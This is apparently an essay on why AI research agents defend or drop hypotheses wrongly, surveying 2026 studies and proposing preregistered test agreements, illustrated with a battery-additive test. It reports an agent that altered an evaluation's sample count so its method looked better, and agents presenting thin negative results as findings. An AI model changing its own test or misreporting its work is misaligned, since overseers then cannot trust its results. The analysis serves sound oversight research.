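Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, studied why agents reach wrong conclusions even when they have the evidence for the right ones. They built simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three external signals, and three measurable traits. A hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, made each organism abnormal. The agent could run up to 31 experiments in which it raised, lowered or blocked genes or switched on signals. It then had to name the fault, and then propose a treatment that would return the traits to normal.

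All seven models the researchers tested were better at treating the organism than at finding the fault. On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 found a working treatment every time but named the right fault in only 55% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also found a working treatment every time but named the right fault in only 35%. A treatment can work by compensating for a fault without correcting it, so a successful treatment did not show that the agent had understood the problem.

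Because the researchers had built the networks, they could calculate the result of every possible experiment. In 43 of their 60 organisms, at least one other fault would have produced the same initial symptoms but could be distinguished from the real one by experiment. In 91% of sessions on these organisms, the agent ran at least one such experiment before giving its diagnosis, yet the diagnosis was right in only 30% of those sessions. Agents typically ran another 16 experiments after first meeting this evidence, so it had not come too late to use. In one session, three experiments in a row favoured the true fault over a fault in a gene called G008, but the agent ran 14 more experiments and then diagnosed the fault in G008.

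Further experiments suggest that this behavior has a cause other than stubbornness. Gogleva and colleagues showed all seven models the same 43 real logs, one per organism and nearly all from Claude Opus 4.6, with varying amounts of help.

| What each model received | Share of correct answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| The log, two possible faults, and the result each fault predicted for every experiment | 0.88–1.00 |
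| The log and the two possible faults | 0.51–0.74 |
| The log alone | 0.37–0.77 |

When the models were given each explanation's predictions, they could find the decisive result in a log of about 22 experiments and draw the right conclusion from it. Every model did worse when it had to work out the predictions itself. The models almost always chose one of the two faults instead of answering that the evidence was inconclusive, so guessing would have scored about 0.5, and the weakest model barely beat that. Their main difficulty was working out what each explanation predicted. An agent that doesn't know what its hypothesis predicts can't tell when a result contradicts it.

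The researchers also gave the models a current hypothesis, a single decisive result, and the result to expect under each of two faults. Six of the seven models almost always kept the hypothesis when the result supported it and gave it up when the result contradicted it. The exception, DeepSeek V3, gave up a contradicted hypothesis 94% of the time but kept a supported one only 74% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that models do not simply keep a hypothesis whatever the result. But the researchers had assigned these hypotheses for a single question, and a model that has recommended additive X to a company and argued for it at length might behave differently.

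Agents that both raised and lowered the faulty gene or signal diagnosed the fault correctly 71% of the time, compared with 4% for agents that changed it in only one direction. Testing in both directions may make the evidence easier to interpret, or agents may do it mostly when they already suspect the right cause.

The organisms are much simpler than real ones, and the agents did not know the equations that governed them. The battery checkers also start with an advantage, because the answerer has already predicted 650 cycles and the result of 510 is clearly lower. Difficulty is more likely to arise in explaining the shortfall. Damp might have destroyed the additive or worn out the cells, and these explanations predict different lifetimes for damp cells without the additive. An answerer that has not worked out both lifetimes could run the right experiment and still draw the wrong conclusion,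 which is one reason to write down both predictions before the run.

### Claims that an agent's own data contradict

Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found agents defending explanations that their own results ruled out. He gave them a simulation of a light detector buried in ice and asked whether the arrival times of light could distinguish electrons from muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. Claude Opus 4.6 did the task 20 times under four different prompts, and two Gemini 2.5 models did it eight times in all. In four of the Claude runs and three of the Gemini runs, the agent's result held up on its own data, but its physical explanation either contradicted the data or went beyond the conditions the data supported.

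Three of the Claude agents made the same mistake. They measured the share of light that arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event. At a distance of 10 metres, the average was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst. But the electron events contained about eight times as many photons, and a few late arrivals made the whole event longer, which also lengthened its first quarter. When Eulig counted the light that arrived within the first nanosecond in the same data, he found 17% for electrons and 37% for muons. None of the three agents had made this calculation, so they did not explain away the contrary result because they had never seen it.

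In the other four runs, the agent's claims contradicted its own table. One Gemini agent argued that light from electrons must always be more spread out in time than light from muons, but its table showed a wider spread for muons at two of the three distances. The fourth Claude agent claimed that the geometry of a muon's path spreads the light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but it had measured a spread of 6.7 nanoseconds. It also dismissed the better way of telling the particles apart as unreliable, although its own figures showed otherwise. This case comes closest in these experiments to an agent explaining away evidence it already had.

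The same agent had just rejected a false claim on good evidence. Eulig had planted the claim that electrons produce a larger share of early light in its prompt and in four others. All five Claude agents found that their data contradicted this and said so. Five runs are too few to show that agents are more critical of other people's claims than of their own. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the prompt included an instruction to calculate the quantity that exposed the false claim, while nothing forced the agents to check their own explanations in the same way.

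Eulig classified all 28 runs himself, and they all concern one detector. He presents them as proof that this failure happens and makes no claim about how often.

### Tests that a hypothesis is likely to pass

An agent can keep a wrong hypothesis without ignoring or misreading any results if it never runs a test that could contradict it. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Failing to Falsify*, using a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player learns that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule and tries to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers. Many people guess something like "even numbers that go up by two" and then try 8, 10, 12, which also fits. They could keep doing this forever without discovering that the rule is "increasing numbers". Trying 3, 9, 20, which breaks the guessed rule but fits the real one, would show them that their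 guess was too narrow.

The researchers wrote new rules and gave language models 45 turns to find each one. They tested eleven set-ups, counting three Qwen models twice, once with written-out reasoning and once without. For every ten tests that fitted its current guess, each set-up ran between one and seven that broke it. The set-ups found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and those that ran a higher proportion of guess-breaking tests tended to do better.

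Psychologists have pointed out that testing a case that fits a hypothesis can still refute the hypothesis if the true rule is narrower. The battery test works this way, because the checkers try the additive in the kind of cell where it ought to work, and the cell can still fail. The strategy did badly in this game because most of the hidden rules were broader than the models' hypotheses.

Two prompts that psychologists had developed for people also helped some of the models. With the first, the player picks a property of the last test and tries its opposite. With the second, the player looks for two rules at once, one for the sets that fit and one for the sets that don't. Among the six set-ups that wrote out their reasoning, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. Among the five that didn't, the first prompt raised the average from 19% to 25%, and the second lowered it to 13%.

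Training can make the improvement last without a special prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the tests it had chosen while following the "opposites" prompt. The model then did better at a different game, in which the player has to discover which objects switch on a machine, and at correcting its own mathematics. With up to five retries, it solved 60% of the problems in a difficult competition, compared with 33% before the training. A larger Qwen model improved only slightly on the mathematics, and that improvement could have been chance. At least in small models, it seems that developers can partly train away the preference for tests that are likely to confirm a guess.

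### How often do agents blame the test?

None of the studies above counts how often an agent accepts that a result contradicts its hypothesis and then blames an auxiliary assumption. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* has the closest figures. It found that agents kept a hypothesis fixed while repeatedly adjusting the test in 13% of transcripts for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17% for GPT-4o and 4% for GPT-OSS-120B.

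The researchers call this behaviour ad hoc rescue in one passage but list it among the productive patterns in a table. The inconsistency is understandable, because the behaviour can be justified. The OPERA physicists, for example, kept their belief in special relativity and adjusted their apparatus until they found a loose cable, and they were right to. We can't tell such a case from an excuse without knowing whether the test really was faulty, and the labels do not record that.

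Most of these experiments also gave the agents little to blame for a failed prediction. In the number game, a program checks without error whether each set fits the rule. The readings from the simulated organisms are accurate apart from a little noise. An agent that blamed the instruments would nearly always be wrong, so these experiments can't show what agents do when an excuse is plausible, as it is when a battery was assembled by hand.

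A direct measurement would need some tests that fail because the test is faulty, not because the hypothesis is false. Researchers could give agents a mixture of true and false hypotheses and secretly plant faults, such as a miscalibrated sensor, in some of the experiments. They could then count how often the agents blamed the test for a failed result when the test was sound and when it was faulty. An agent with good judgement would blame faulty tests much more often than sound ones, while one that makes excuses would blame both about equally often. Researchers could also find out whether agents make more excuses for their own ideas by telling some agents that a hypothesis was their own and others that it came from somebody else.

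Until someone does this, the evidence is mainly anecdotal. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a project in which the agent running the experiments often blamed errors on libraries, the ready-made code its programs relied on. It would then return to older versions from its training data and insist that these were correct. The agent was blaming an auxiliary assumption, though it was defending its program more than a scientific claim.

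Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, describe an agent that changed the test itself. To save time, it altered the number of samples in an evaluation, which happened to make its method look better than the competing methods. The researchers now forbid their agents to change the measure of success, the test data or the definition of the problem. The agent may not have meant to cheat, but the effect was the same as if the answerer had quietly changed the cycling machine's criterion for a worn-out cell.

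An agent can also protect a theory by adjusting the numbers in it. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, asked eleven models to discover the laws of 22 simulated worlds whose physics differs from ours. The models could run several rounds of experiments, then had to predict how objects would move and explain why. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, and these kept improving with more rounds, but its explanations stopped improving after the fourth round, while Claude Opus 4.7's improved up to the sixteenth and last. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then tune its parameters to fit later results. That would be a mild form of explaining away, since a law with enough adjustable parameters can be made to fit almost any result. The researchers base their suggestion mainly on the scores, but it also fits their analysis of failed runs,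 where GPT-5.5 most often failed because it hadn't considered the right kind of law.

In the same experiments, the researchers added a great deal of random error to the readings. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed it and designed experiments that the noise would affect less. This was more useful than complaining about noisy instruments, though that complaint would have been justified in both of the worlds it studied. The agent could still explain one world well when the noise was half as large as the variation in the objects' motion. In the other, which had only two particles, its explanations collapsed once the noise passed 20%.

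### Caveats in place of a new approach

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, watched agents respond to criticism over several days. They took the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credits for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a submission to a leading conference. They rejected both of the agent's papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

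The agents had instructions to send drafts to AI reviewers as they worked. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that.

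A caveat can work much like an excuse, even though it is often honest and is better than hiding a problem. An agent that writes "the effect may depend on the dryness of the electrolyte" admits that the test was weak but does nothing to strengthen it, and it keeps its claim about the additive. These agents could have done more, since each finished with hours to spare and over half of its model budget unspent.

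The researchers repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures. The evidence still covers only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the project, that their co-authors disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they had become locked into a view and could not use the feedback.

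### Giving up a sound idea

The agents that held on to weak findings also abandoned promising ideas too quickly. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents proposed research directions much like those the human authors had taken, then rejected them after trying them on small datasets that the agents had picked by hand or made up. The agents presented these negative results as substantial findings. If a test is so small that it would miss a real effect half the time, a failure should lower confidence in the idea only from, say, 0.70 to about 0.54, which is little reason to drop it.

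A software fault can have the same effect. Zimmer and colleagues found that when a program crashed, their agents often declared that the method didn't work and moved on to another. In one case a program ran out of memory, and the agent concluded that the method couldn't handle large problems. When it investigated further, it found that the program was building a huge table of numbers it didn't need. Without the table, the method ran and clearly outperformed the standard approach.

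Zimmer and colleagues now tell their agents to treat a crash as a sign of a bug, not of a bad idea, so the agent must find the fault, fix it and rerun the experiment. They also forbid the agents to draw conclusions from small trial runs, which are only for catching bugs. They say that every rule responds to a failure they had seen, but they don't report how often each failure occurred or how much the rules reduced it.

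*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes similar cases. Small programming errors could lead the system to rethink a whole research idea when it only needed to correct one experiment, so the researchers began planning several hypotheses for each idea. In another attempt, the agent ran into time limits after 1% of its planned training. It treated the delay as an error and replaced the method under test with a simpler one. Even if the new program had run to the end, its result would have provided little evidence for or against the original idea.

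Agents can also abandon a hypothesis when the evidence gives them no reason to. Gogleva and colleagues included 43 results that could not distinguish between two faults because both predicted almost the same reading. When asked which fault the result supported, the models correctly answered that it was undecided in only 30% to 53% of cases. Otherwise, they usually chose the fault whose predicted reading was numerically closer to the observed one. When given a hypothesis to keep or revise, the models abandoned it because of such a result in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases, depending on the model.

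An answerer that defends false answers and retracts true ones is a poor judge of its own failed test. Suppose that after a failure it defends 90% of its true answers and 70% of its false ones. If the failure has lowered the checkers' confidence in the additive to 0.48, the answerer's defense should raise it only to about 0.55. A retraction would be more informative and should lower their confidence to about 0.24, because the answerer retracts 30% of its false answers but only 10% of its true ones. The 90% and 70% are invented, but an experiment with planted faults could measure the real figures for a particular system.

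## How can the assumptions be fixed before the test is run?

Seeing the 510 cycles gives the answerer a new reason to doubt the electrolyte. The checkers can avoid much of the argument by asking for its doubts before anyone knows the result. They can record the doubts in a test agreement, a document that sets out the prediction, the auxiliary assumptions, how to check each assumption, and which verdict follows from each outcome.

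### A test agreement for additive X

The agreement begins with the prediction. The original figure of 650 cycles depended on how long the new cells would have lasted without the additive. So the checkers now plan to build ten cells with additive X and ten without it, all from the same batch of materials, and test all twenty on the same machine. The answerer predicts that the treated cells will last, on average, at least 1.3 times as long as the untreated ones. If the untreated cells average 500 cycles, the threshold is still 650.

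An additive that lengthens cycle life by exactly 30% would miss this threshold about half the time by chance. Before the test, the answerer should either name a threshold it expects to clear comfortably or ask for more cells. Otherwise it can blame any narrow failure on unlucky cells.

The agreement also states what the main rival explanation predicts. If the additive does nothing, the ratio should be about 1.0. If it helps a little, the ratio might be 1.1, which would also count against the answer. Writing these figures down is useful because Gogleva and colleagues found that AI models interpret evidence much better when they are given each explanation's predictions.

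Next, the answerer says how likely each auxiliary assumption is to be true, and the two sides agree on a check, a limit and who will do the checking. The figures here are invented.

| Auxiliary | Answerer's confidence | Check and limit | Who checks, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The additive is pure | 99% | Purity of at least 99.5% | Outside laboratory, before filling |
| The electrolyte is dry enough | 98% | At most 20 parts per million of water | Company chemist, before filling |
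| The cells are sound | 95% | First-charge capacity within 2% of the design | Checkers, in the first week |
| The temperature stays steady | 99% | 24 to 26°C throughout | Checkers, from a separate logger |
| The cycling machine reads correctly | 98% | Within 0.1% of a reference meter | Outside technician, before and after the run |
| The untreated cells are ordinary | 97% | Average life of 450 to 550 cycles | Checkers, from the machine's log |
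| Nothing unlisted disturbs the result | 95% | None | Nobody |

By accepting a limit of 20 parts per million of water, the answerer agrees that this much water does not harm the additive. If the chemist measures 15, the answerer cannot say a year later that 15 was too much.

The last row is the ceteris paribus clause. It has no check, but the answerer can still say how much it trusts it.

If the seven statements are independent, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.82. If the company began with 70% confidence in the additive, a failed test without any checks would lower this to about 29%, by Strevens's formula. If all six checks succeed and are reliable, only the 5% doubt in the last row remains, and the same failure would lower the company's confidence to about 10%.

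### Verdicts, reruns and the record

Six pass-or-fail checks and a test with two possible results make 2⁷ = 128 combinations. The verdict table can be much shorter, because any failed check voids the test.

| | Ratio of at least 1.3 | Ratio below 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All six checks succeed | Pass | Failure |
| At least one check fails | Void test | Void test |
| Nobody carried out one of the checks | Void test | Void test |

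A void test counts neither for nor against the answer. If the treated cells do well in slightly damp electrolyte, the answerer may object that the result should count, since the damp is unlikely to have helped them, and it might be right. But if the checkers kept the good results of faulty tests and threw out the bad ones, the answerer would gain from every fault. If the answerer is sure that a particular fault can only shorten a cell's life, it can ask for an exception before the run.

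If a check is missing, the test is void and must be rerun, because otherwise the checkers could cause a failure by being careless. The checkers should pay for the rerun, and the need for one should not affect the answerer's record.

Whoever judges the checks should not know how long the treated cells lasted, so that hopes about the result can't influence a borderline reading. Five of the six checks need no cycle counts, and the other needs only those of the untreated cells. Most of the work also comes early. If the chemist finds too much water before anyone fills a cell, the company loses a few days instead of most of a year.

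The agreement might allow one rerun after a void test and none after a failure, since repeating failed tests gives a false answer extra chances to pass. Void tests can be repeated without that risk as long as the checks don't depend on the result, so the reason to limit them is cost. After two void tests, the company can record the answer as untested and decide whether to spend more on it.

The checkers keep the agreement and the results of every run somewhere the answerer cannot write to. They can also compute a cryptographic hash of the agreement, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone changed a single letter. If they deposit the hash with an outsider on the day they sign, anyone can later confirm that the agreement is the original.

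### The price of an excuse

Suppose an answerer takes part in ten independent tests. Before each one, it names the auxiliary it considers most doubtful and rates it 98% safe. If these ratings are accurate, the probability that three or more of the ten auxiliaries turn out false is about 0.0009. An answerer that blames these auxiliaries for three failures has been very unlucky, was overconfident before the tests, or is making excuses now. The checkers can do this calculation without knowing any chemistry.

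This calculation depends on the answerer naming the auxiliary in advance. If each test relies on ten auxiliaries, each rated 98% likely to be true, and the answerer may blame any of them, there is an 18% chance that at least one is false. Three or more tests in ten would then have a false auxiliary about 27% of the time, which is no cause for suspicion. The checkers should therefore also ask for the probability that the whole list is true, and judge the answerer's excuses against that.

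The answerer could give its auxiliaries low ratings so that it loses little by blaming one of them for a failed test. But if it rates six independent auxiliaries at 70% each, the probability that all six are true is only about 12%. The checkers can see before they spend anything that the test is not worth running, and they would ask for better materials or a different design.

The checkers can also score the ratings so that accurate ones do best. Under the Brier score, the penalty for each rating is the square of its distance from the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. If an auxiliary is true 80% of the time, a rating of 80% gets an average penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.19 for a rating of 98% and 0.20 for a rating of 60%. The score may not affect how an AI system rates auxiliaries, but the checkers can still use it to decide how far to trust the next set of ratings.

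### After a failure

Suppose all six checks succeed, and the untreated cells last 500 cycles while the treated ones last 510. The verdict is a failure. The answerer then suggests that vapour from a cleaning solvent got into the cells and reacted with the additive. Because nobody listed the vapour beforehand, it cannot void the test.

The answerer can still pursue the idea as a new claim with its own prediction. It might predict that cells filled in a room without the solvent will show a ratio of at least 1.3, while cells filled in the old room will again show about 1.0. It also has to say how confident it is. Until somebody runs this test, the earlier result still counts as a failure and the company does not put the additive into production.

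This excuse reduces the answerer's credibility somewhat whether or not it is true. If the vapour was to blame, something unlisted did interfere, although the answerer had been 95% confident that nothing would. If the vapour was harmless, the answerer's new claim was wrong. One miss at 95% confidence means little, because claims accurately rated at 95% still turn out false one time in twenty, but several misses would be hard to explain by chance.

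A true answer can fail under these rules for a reason nobody could have listed, much as Prout's claim about atomic weights did. The rules let people keep working on such an answer. The company should decide whether to pay for that work based on what the additive would be worth and how the answerer's earlier excuses turned out.

### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

Software can already enforce part of such an agreement on AI agents. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which makes an agent register each hypothesis with a predicted observation, a probability and a written reason for that probability. The software adds every later event to a permanent log. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry would break the chain of hashes.

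The agent can change a hypothesis's probability only by attaching evidence. It can declare the hypothesis supported only if the probability has reached 0.8, and refuted only if the probability has fallen to 0.2. If the agent cannot test a hypothesis further, it has to shelve it and say why.

To rescue a refuted hypothesis, an agent must register a new one, and the verdict on the old one stands. In one run, the agent tried to explain how metal atoms arrange themselves in a family of oxides. It assigned a probability of 0.50 to an explanation based on the atoms' electrons, and the evidence lowered this to 0.14. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. Anyone reading the log can see both the attempted repair and its failure.

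The researchers tried the protocol on three questions about which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces favours, and why. The agent, based on GPT-5.5, produced between 10 and 20 hypotheses for each question and resolved all of them. On one question, the researchers compared three runs of this agent with three runs of an ordinary planning agent that used the same model. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and never explicitly updated a probability. The agent using the protocol usually followed a piece of evidence with an update. The design of the comparison partly explains this difference, because only the agent using the protocol had a tool for recording probabilities, and the researchers counted its use of that tool.

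Weaker models used the protocol less well. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved on average. In one of three runs, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

The protocol also lets the agent decide whether a calculation is trustworthy enough to count. A result that the agent does not certify stays in the log without changing any probability. The agent could therefore protect its hypothesis by dismissing an unwelcome result as unreliable, though a reader of the log could see that it had done so. The researchers suggest replacing the agent's judgement with automatic checks or an independent auditor. For the battery, the checkers would also want a separate entry for each auxiliary assumption, which the protocol does not require.

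### Prior commitment among scientists

Scientists who preregister a study publish a dated plan of their hypotheses, methods and analyses before they collect data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and, before anyone knows the results, decides whether to publish the study, so the researchers don't need a positive result to get published. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and many others followed.

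Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues (2020) report in *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* that preregistered tests in psychology rarely remove all flexibility from the analysis or state unambiguously what would falsify the prediction. They don't think practice alone will solve this. In their experience, even highly motivated researchers cannot supply the numbers a plan needs, because they don't know how strongly their procedures affect people or how much their measurements vary. Many instead use a conventional "medium" effect or their software's default settings.

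Scheel and colleagues trace the problem to what Meehl called the derivation chain, the series of premises that leads from a theory to a predicted observation. If researchers have not worked out the chain, a precise prediction is arbitrary. They recommend doing the groundwork first, including pilot studies that reveal hidden auxiliaries. In one pilot in rural Bangladesh, a standard task about sharing with other people confused the participants. The task relied on the assumption, among others, that moving from left to right along a scale is a natural way to show an increasing amount.

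A test agreement can fail in the same way. If the answerer has no idea how much water destroys additive X, the limit of 20 parts per million is only a guess. The checkers could first store the additive for a few weeks in electrolyte with different amounts of water and measure how much survives. An entry that neither side can justify suggests that the test is not ready.

Some critics doubt that the timing of a hypothesis matters. Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, accept that a result cannot support a hypothesis if researchers used that result to justify it. But they say readers can detect this circularity by examining the argument, without knowing when somebody thought of the hypothesis. A hypothesis that follows from independent theory and evidence can gain support from a result even if the result inspired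 it. They add that a plan can become unsuitable when something unexpected happens. On this view, an excuse for the 510 cycles that has independent support is not weaker because somebody proposed it after the run.

*A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, a Bayesian Spectacles blog post by an advocate of preregistration, responds to a similar critique. It agrees that timing is irrelevant in principle and that preregistration does not make up for a weak theory, but defends preregistration as protection against hindsight and wishful thinking, which affect even researchers who mean to be fair. It also recommends blinded analysis, which astrophysicists use to stop analysts steering towards the result they want. Battery checkers could similarly number the cells, so that whoever judges whether a cell is sound does not know if it contains the additive.

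Rubin and Donkin's argument is strongest when readers can judge the reasoning for themselves. The checkers often can't, because they may not know enough chemistry to tell a derived excuse from one the answerer fitted to the result. They may also see only the most convincing of 40 excuses. But they can look up whether an excuse was on the list.

### Two theories of consciousness

The most ambitious attempt to fix a test's assumptions in advance concerns two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it through a widespread network, especially the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. In integrated information theory, consciousness is the way a network of neurons acts on itself, and it is located mainly towards the back of the brain.

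In 2018 a group met to work out where the theories' predictions conflict, and the resulting adversarial collaboration is known as Cogitate. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan. Leading supporters of both theories endorsed the predictions, and the team froze the preregistration before collecting any data. Laboratories committed to neither theory would do the experiments. A separate team would check data quality by criteria unrelated to the predictions, and nobody could exclude participants after that check.

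The plan also included a chart of possible outcomes, with green for results that would support a theory and red for results that would count against it. Yellow marked negative results that would be less conclusive because they might stem from the limits of the methods. The two sides had therefore agreed beforehand which negative results could reasonably be blamed on the methods.

Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theory predicted activity at the back of the brain for as long as the image was visible, along with sustained synchrony between visual areas there.

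*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people, including 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the image, enough for integrated information theory to pass that test. But the theory also predicted sustained synchrony, which did not appear. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the two bursts that the workspace theory had predicted.

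Supporters of the workspace theory could not easily blame insensitive methods for the missing second burst. The same analysis found the double burst in ten electrodes elsewhere, and the prefrontal cortex had responded strongly when the same images appeared. The missing synchrony was easier to excuse because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where it was predicted, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. If the plan had set a minimum number of electrodes for each area and voided the test below it, the two sides would have had less to argue about.

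Both sides still argued over the results. Supporters of integrated information theory pointed to the shortage of electrodes and objected that the team had chosen electrodes for analysis by a looser rule than the preregistered one. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted, which changes an auxiliary assumption after the result is known. Supporters of the workspace theory said that the study had confirmed several of their predictions but could not test the most central one, because every image was clearly visible. The original plan does include a second experiment, which compares images people notice with equally strong ones they miss.

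The team had departed from its plan in other ways. It had aimed for 50 patients with electrodes, and because such patients are hard to find, it kept three whose performance fell slightly below the agreed standard. The team disclosed this in its report, so readers can judge whether it matters.

Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a final verdict on either theory and said that researchers still need a formal way to combine evidence from different predictions and methods. A verdict is hard to reach partly because the experiment tested where and when activity occurs in the brain, not the theories' central ideas. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* follows Lakatos in describing a theory as a core surrounded by a belt of auxiliary hypotheses. Melloni and colleagues describe integrated information theory's claim about the back of the brain as an auxiliary prediction,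 so the theory's supporters could give up the location and keep the theory.

Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) also note in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that other theories of consciousness share some of the predictions Cogitate tested, so a failure counts against a class of prediction and does little to show which theory is right. The answer about additive X avoids most of these difficulties because its only claim is a gain in cycle life, which the experiment measures directly.

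The agreement made the dispute more specific but did not end it. Supporters of integrated information theory said that denser recordings in animals might settle the question of synchrony. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues have since published a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, 2026).

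### Can people agree that nothing else interfered?

When the checkers record a failure, they seem to treat the last row of the agreement as true, though nobody has checked it. Lakatos considered it very risky to accept a ceteris paribus clause by decision, because researchers might reject a true theory too soon. Rubin objects that it is unrealistic to suppose no other factor in the universe affected the result. He adds that researchers are inconsistent if they accept the clause during the test and then go back to studying the factors it rules out. He also argues that accepting the clause achieves nothing if they are going to reconsider those factors before deciding what to do with the theory.

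These are good objections to the idea that a failure refutes the answer, but the test agreement does not require anyone to believe the clause. The answerer gave the clause a probability of 95%, and after the failure the company still gives the additive about 10%. The verdict only determines who has to produce evidence next. Before the run, the company had agreed to spend most of a year testing the additive. After a failure in which every check succeeded, the answerer has to produce the evidence. Similarly, courts acquit a defendant when the prosecution has not proved its case, without having to find that the defendant is innocent.

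Rubin considers a related defence, in which a researcher temporarily acts as a quality controller and rejects any theory that misses the stated criteria. He replies that the refutation becomes illogical as soon as the controller goes back to being a scientist and doubts the clause again. The company avoids this objection because it has only decided not to use the additive on the present evidence, and does not claim to have refuted the answer. That decision can be sensible even if one of its chemists still suspects the solvent.

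The rule isn't redundant either, because without it the checkers would have to investigate every new doubt or accept it. Rubin would prefer researchers to compare all the possible explanations and tentatively choose the best. That is reasonable for scientists who understand the subject and have no deadline. Here, the answerer is best able to compare the explanations, but its own claim is the one being tested.

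The burden of proof will sometimes fall on a true answer. If the clause really is false 5% of the time, and the interference always hides the additive's effect, about one working additive in twenty will fail the test even though every check succeeds. The company can reduce this risk by testing the clause before the run. In a passage Rubin quotes, Lakatos describes doing this by assuming that other factors are at work, specifying them, and testing each one. If many of these assumptions prove false, the clause is well supported.

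For the battery, the answerer might suspect the solvent vapour, light falling on the electrolyte, or a new supplier for the plastic film between the electrodes. The checkers could expose some electrolyte to the vapour for a week and measure how much additive is left. If the vapour destroys the additive, the absence of vapour becomes another row in the agreement, with its own check. If a dozen such factors prove harmless, the answerer should be more than 95% confident in the clause, and the penalty for later appealing to an unlisted factor will be larger. An answerer could list factors it knows to be harmless and leave out the one that matters, so the checkers should get part of the list from somebody else.

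## How can the assumptions be checked without relying on the AI?

The checkers can do most of the checks in a test agreement without understanding why additive X should work, because they are comparing their materials, instruments and methods with something whose behaviour they already know. Each kind of comparison rules out a different excuse, and if one fails, the test is void under the agreement's verdict table.

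### Calibration

To calibrate an instrument, people use it to measure something whose value they already know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), by Allan Franklin and Slobodan Perovic, gives the example of a new spectrometer, which measures the colours in light. Hydrogen gives off a well-known series of colours. Physicists have reason to trust the spectrometer's other readings if it reproduces this series, and good reason to doubt them if it doesn't.

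In the battery test, calibration removes the excuse that the cycling machine misread the current. The agreement requires comparing the machine with a reference meter before and after the run. But if the machine passes the first comparison and fails the second, nobody knows when it went wrong, and most of a year's work is void. The checkers could also connect a spare channel of the machine to a precision resistor, which hardly changes with age, and read it every week. They would then notice a drift affecting all channels early enough to correct it, but they wouldn't detect a fault confined to another channel.

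LIGO, a pair of American observatories, monitors its detectors in much the same way. It looks for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from colliding black holes and other violent events. Each detector uses laser light to measure tiny changes in the length of its two 4-kilometre arms. *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO* (Weinstein, 2017) describes how physicists push on the detector's mirrors with a second laser and compare the response with what they expect. They repeat this while the detector is running and confirm the calibration by two other methods. An atomic clock and a second GPS receiver check the timing at each site. A second clock like this could have exposed OPERA's loose fibre much sooner.

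Calibration tests only the instrument, and an accurate machine can still be testing a badly built cell.

### Positive and negative controls

A positive control is a run with a known effect, which shows the set-up can detect it. The checkers could build ten more cells with vinylene carbonate, a common additive that lengthens the life of many lithium-ion cells. Suppose the company doesn't normally use it, but knows from earlier work that it makes these cells last about 30% longer. If the vinylene carbonate cells reach 650 cycles and the additive X cells reach 510, the answerer can no longer say the cells were too badly built for any additive to help.

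A negative control is a run in which no effect is expected. The ten untreated cells in the agreement are the negative control, and they remove the excuse that the batch was poor. They also protect the checkers from a false pass, because 660 cycles with additive X is no gain if untreated cells last 655 this time. The checkers have to handle both groups the same way. If they open and stir the bottle to mix in additive X, they should open and stir the untreated bottle for as long. Otherwise the answerer can say that the stirring let in moisture and harmed only the treated cells.

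Together, the controls separate cases that look identical from the additive X cells alone:

| Untreated | Vinylene carbonate | Additive X | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
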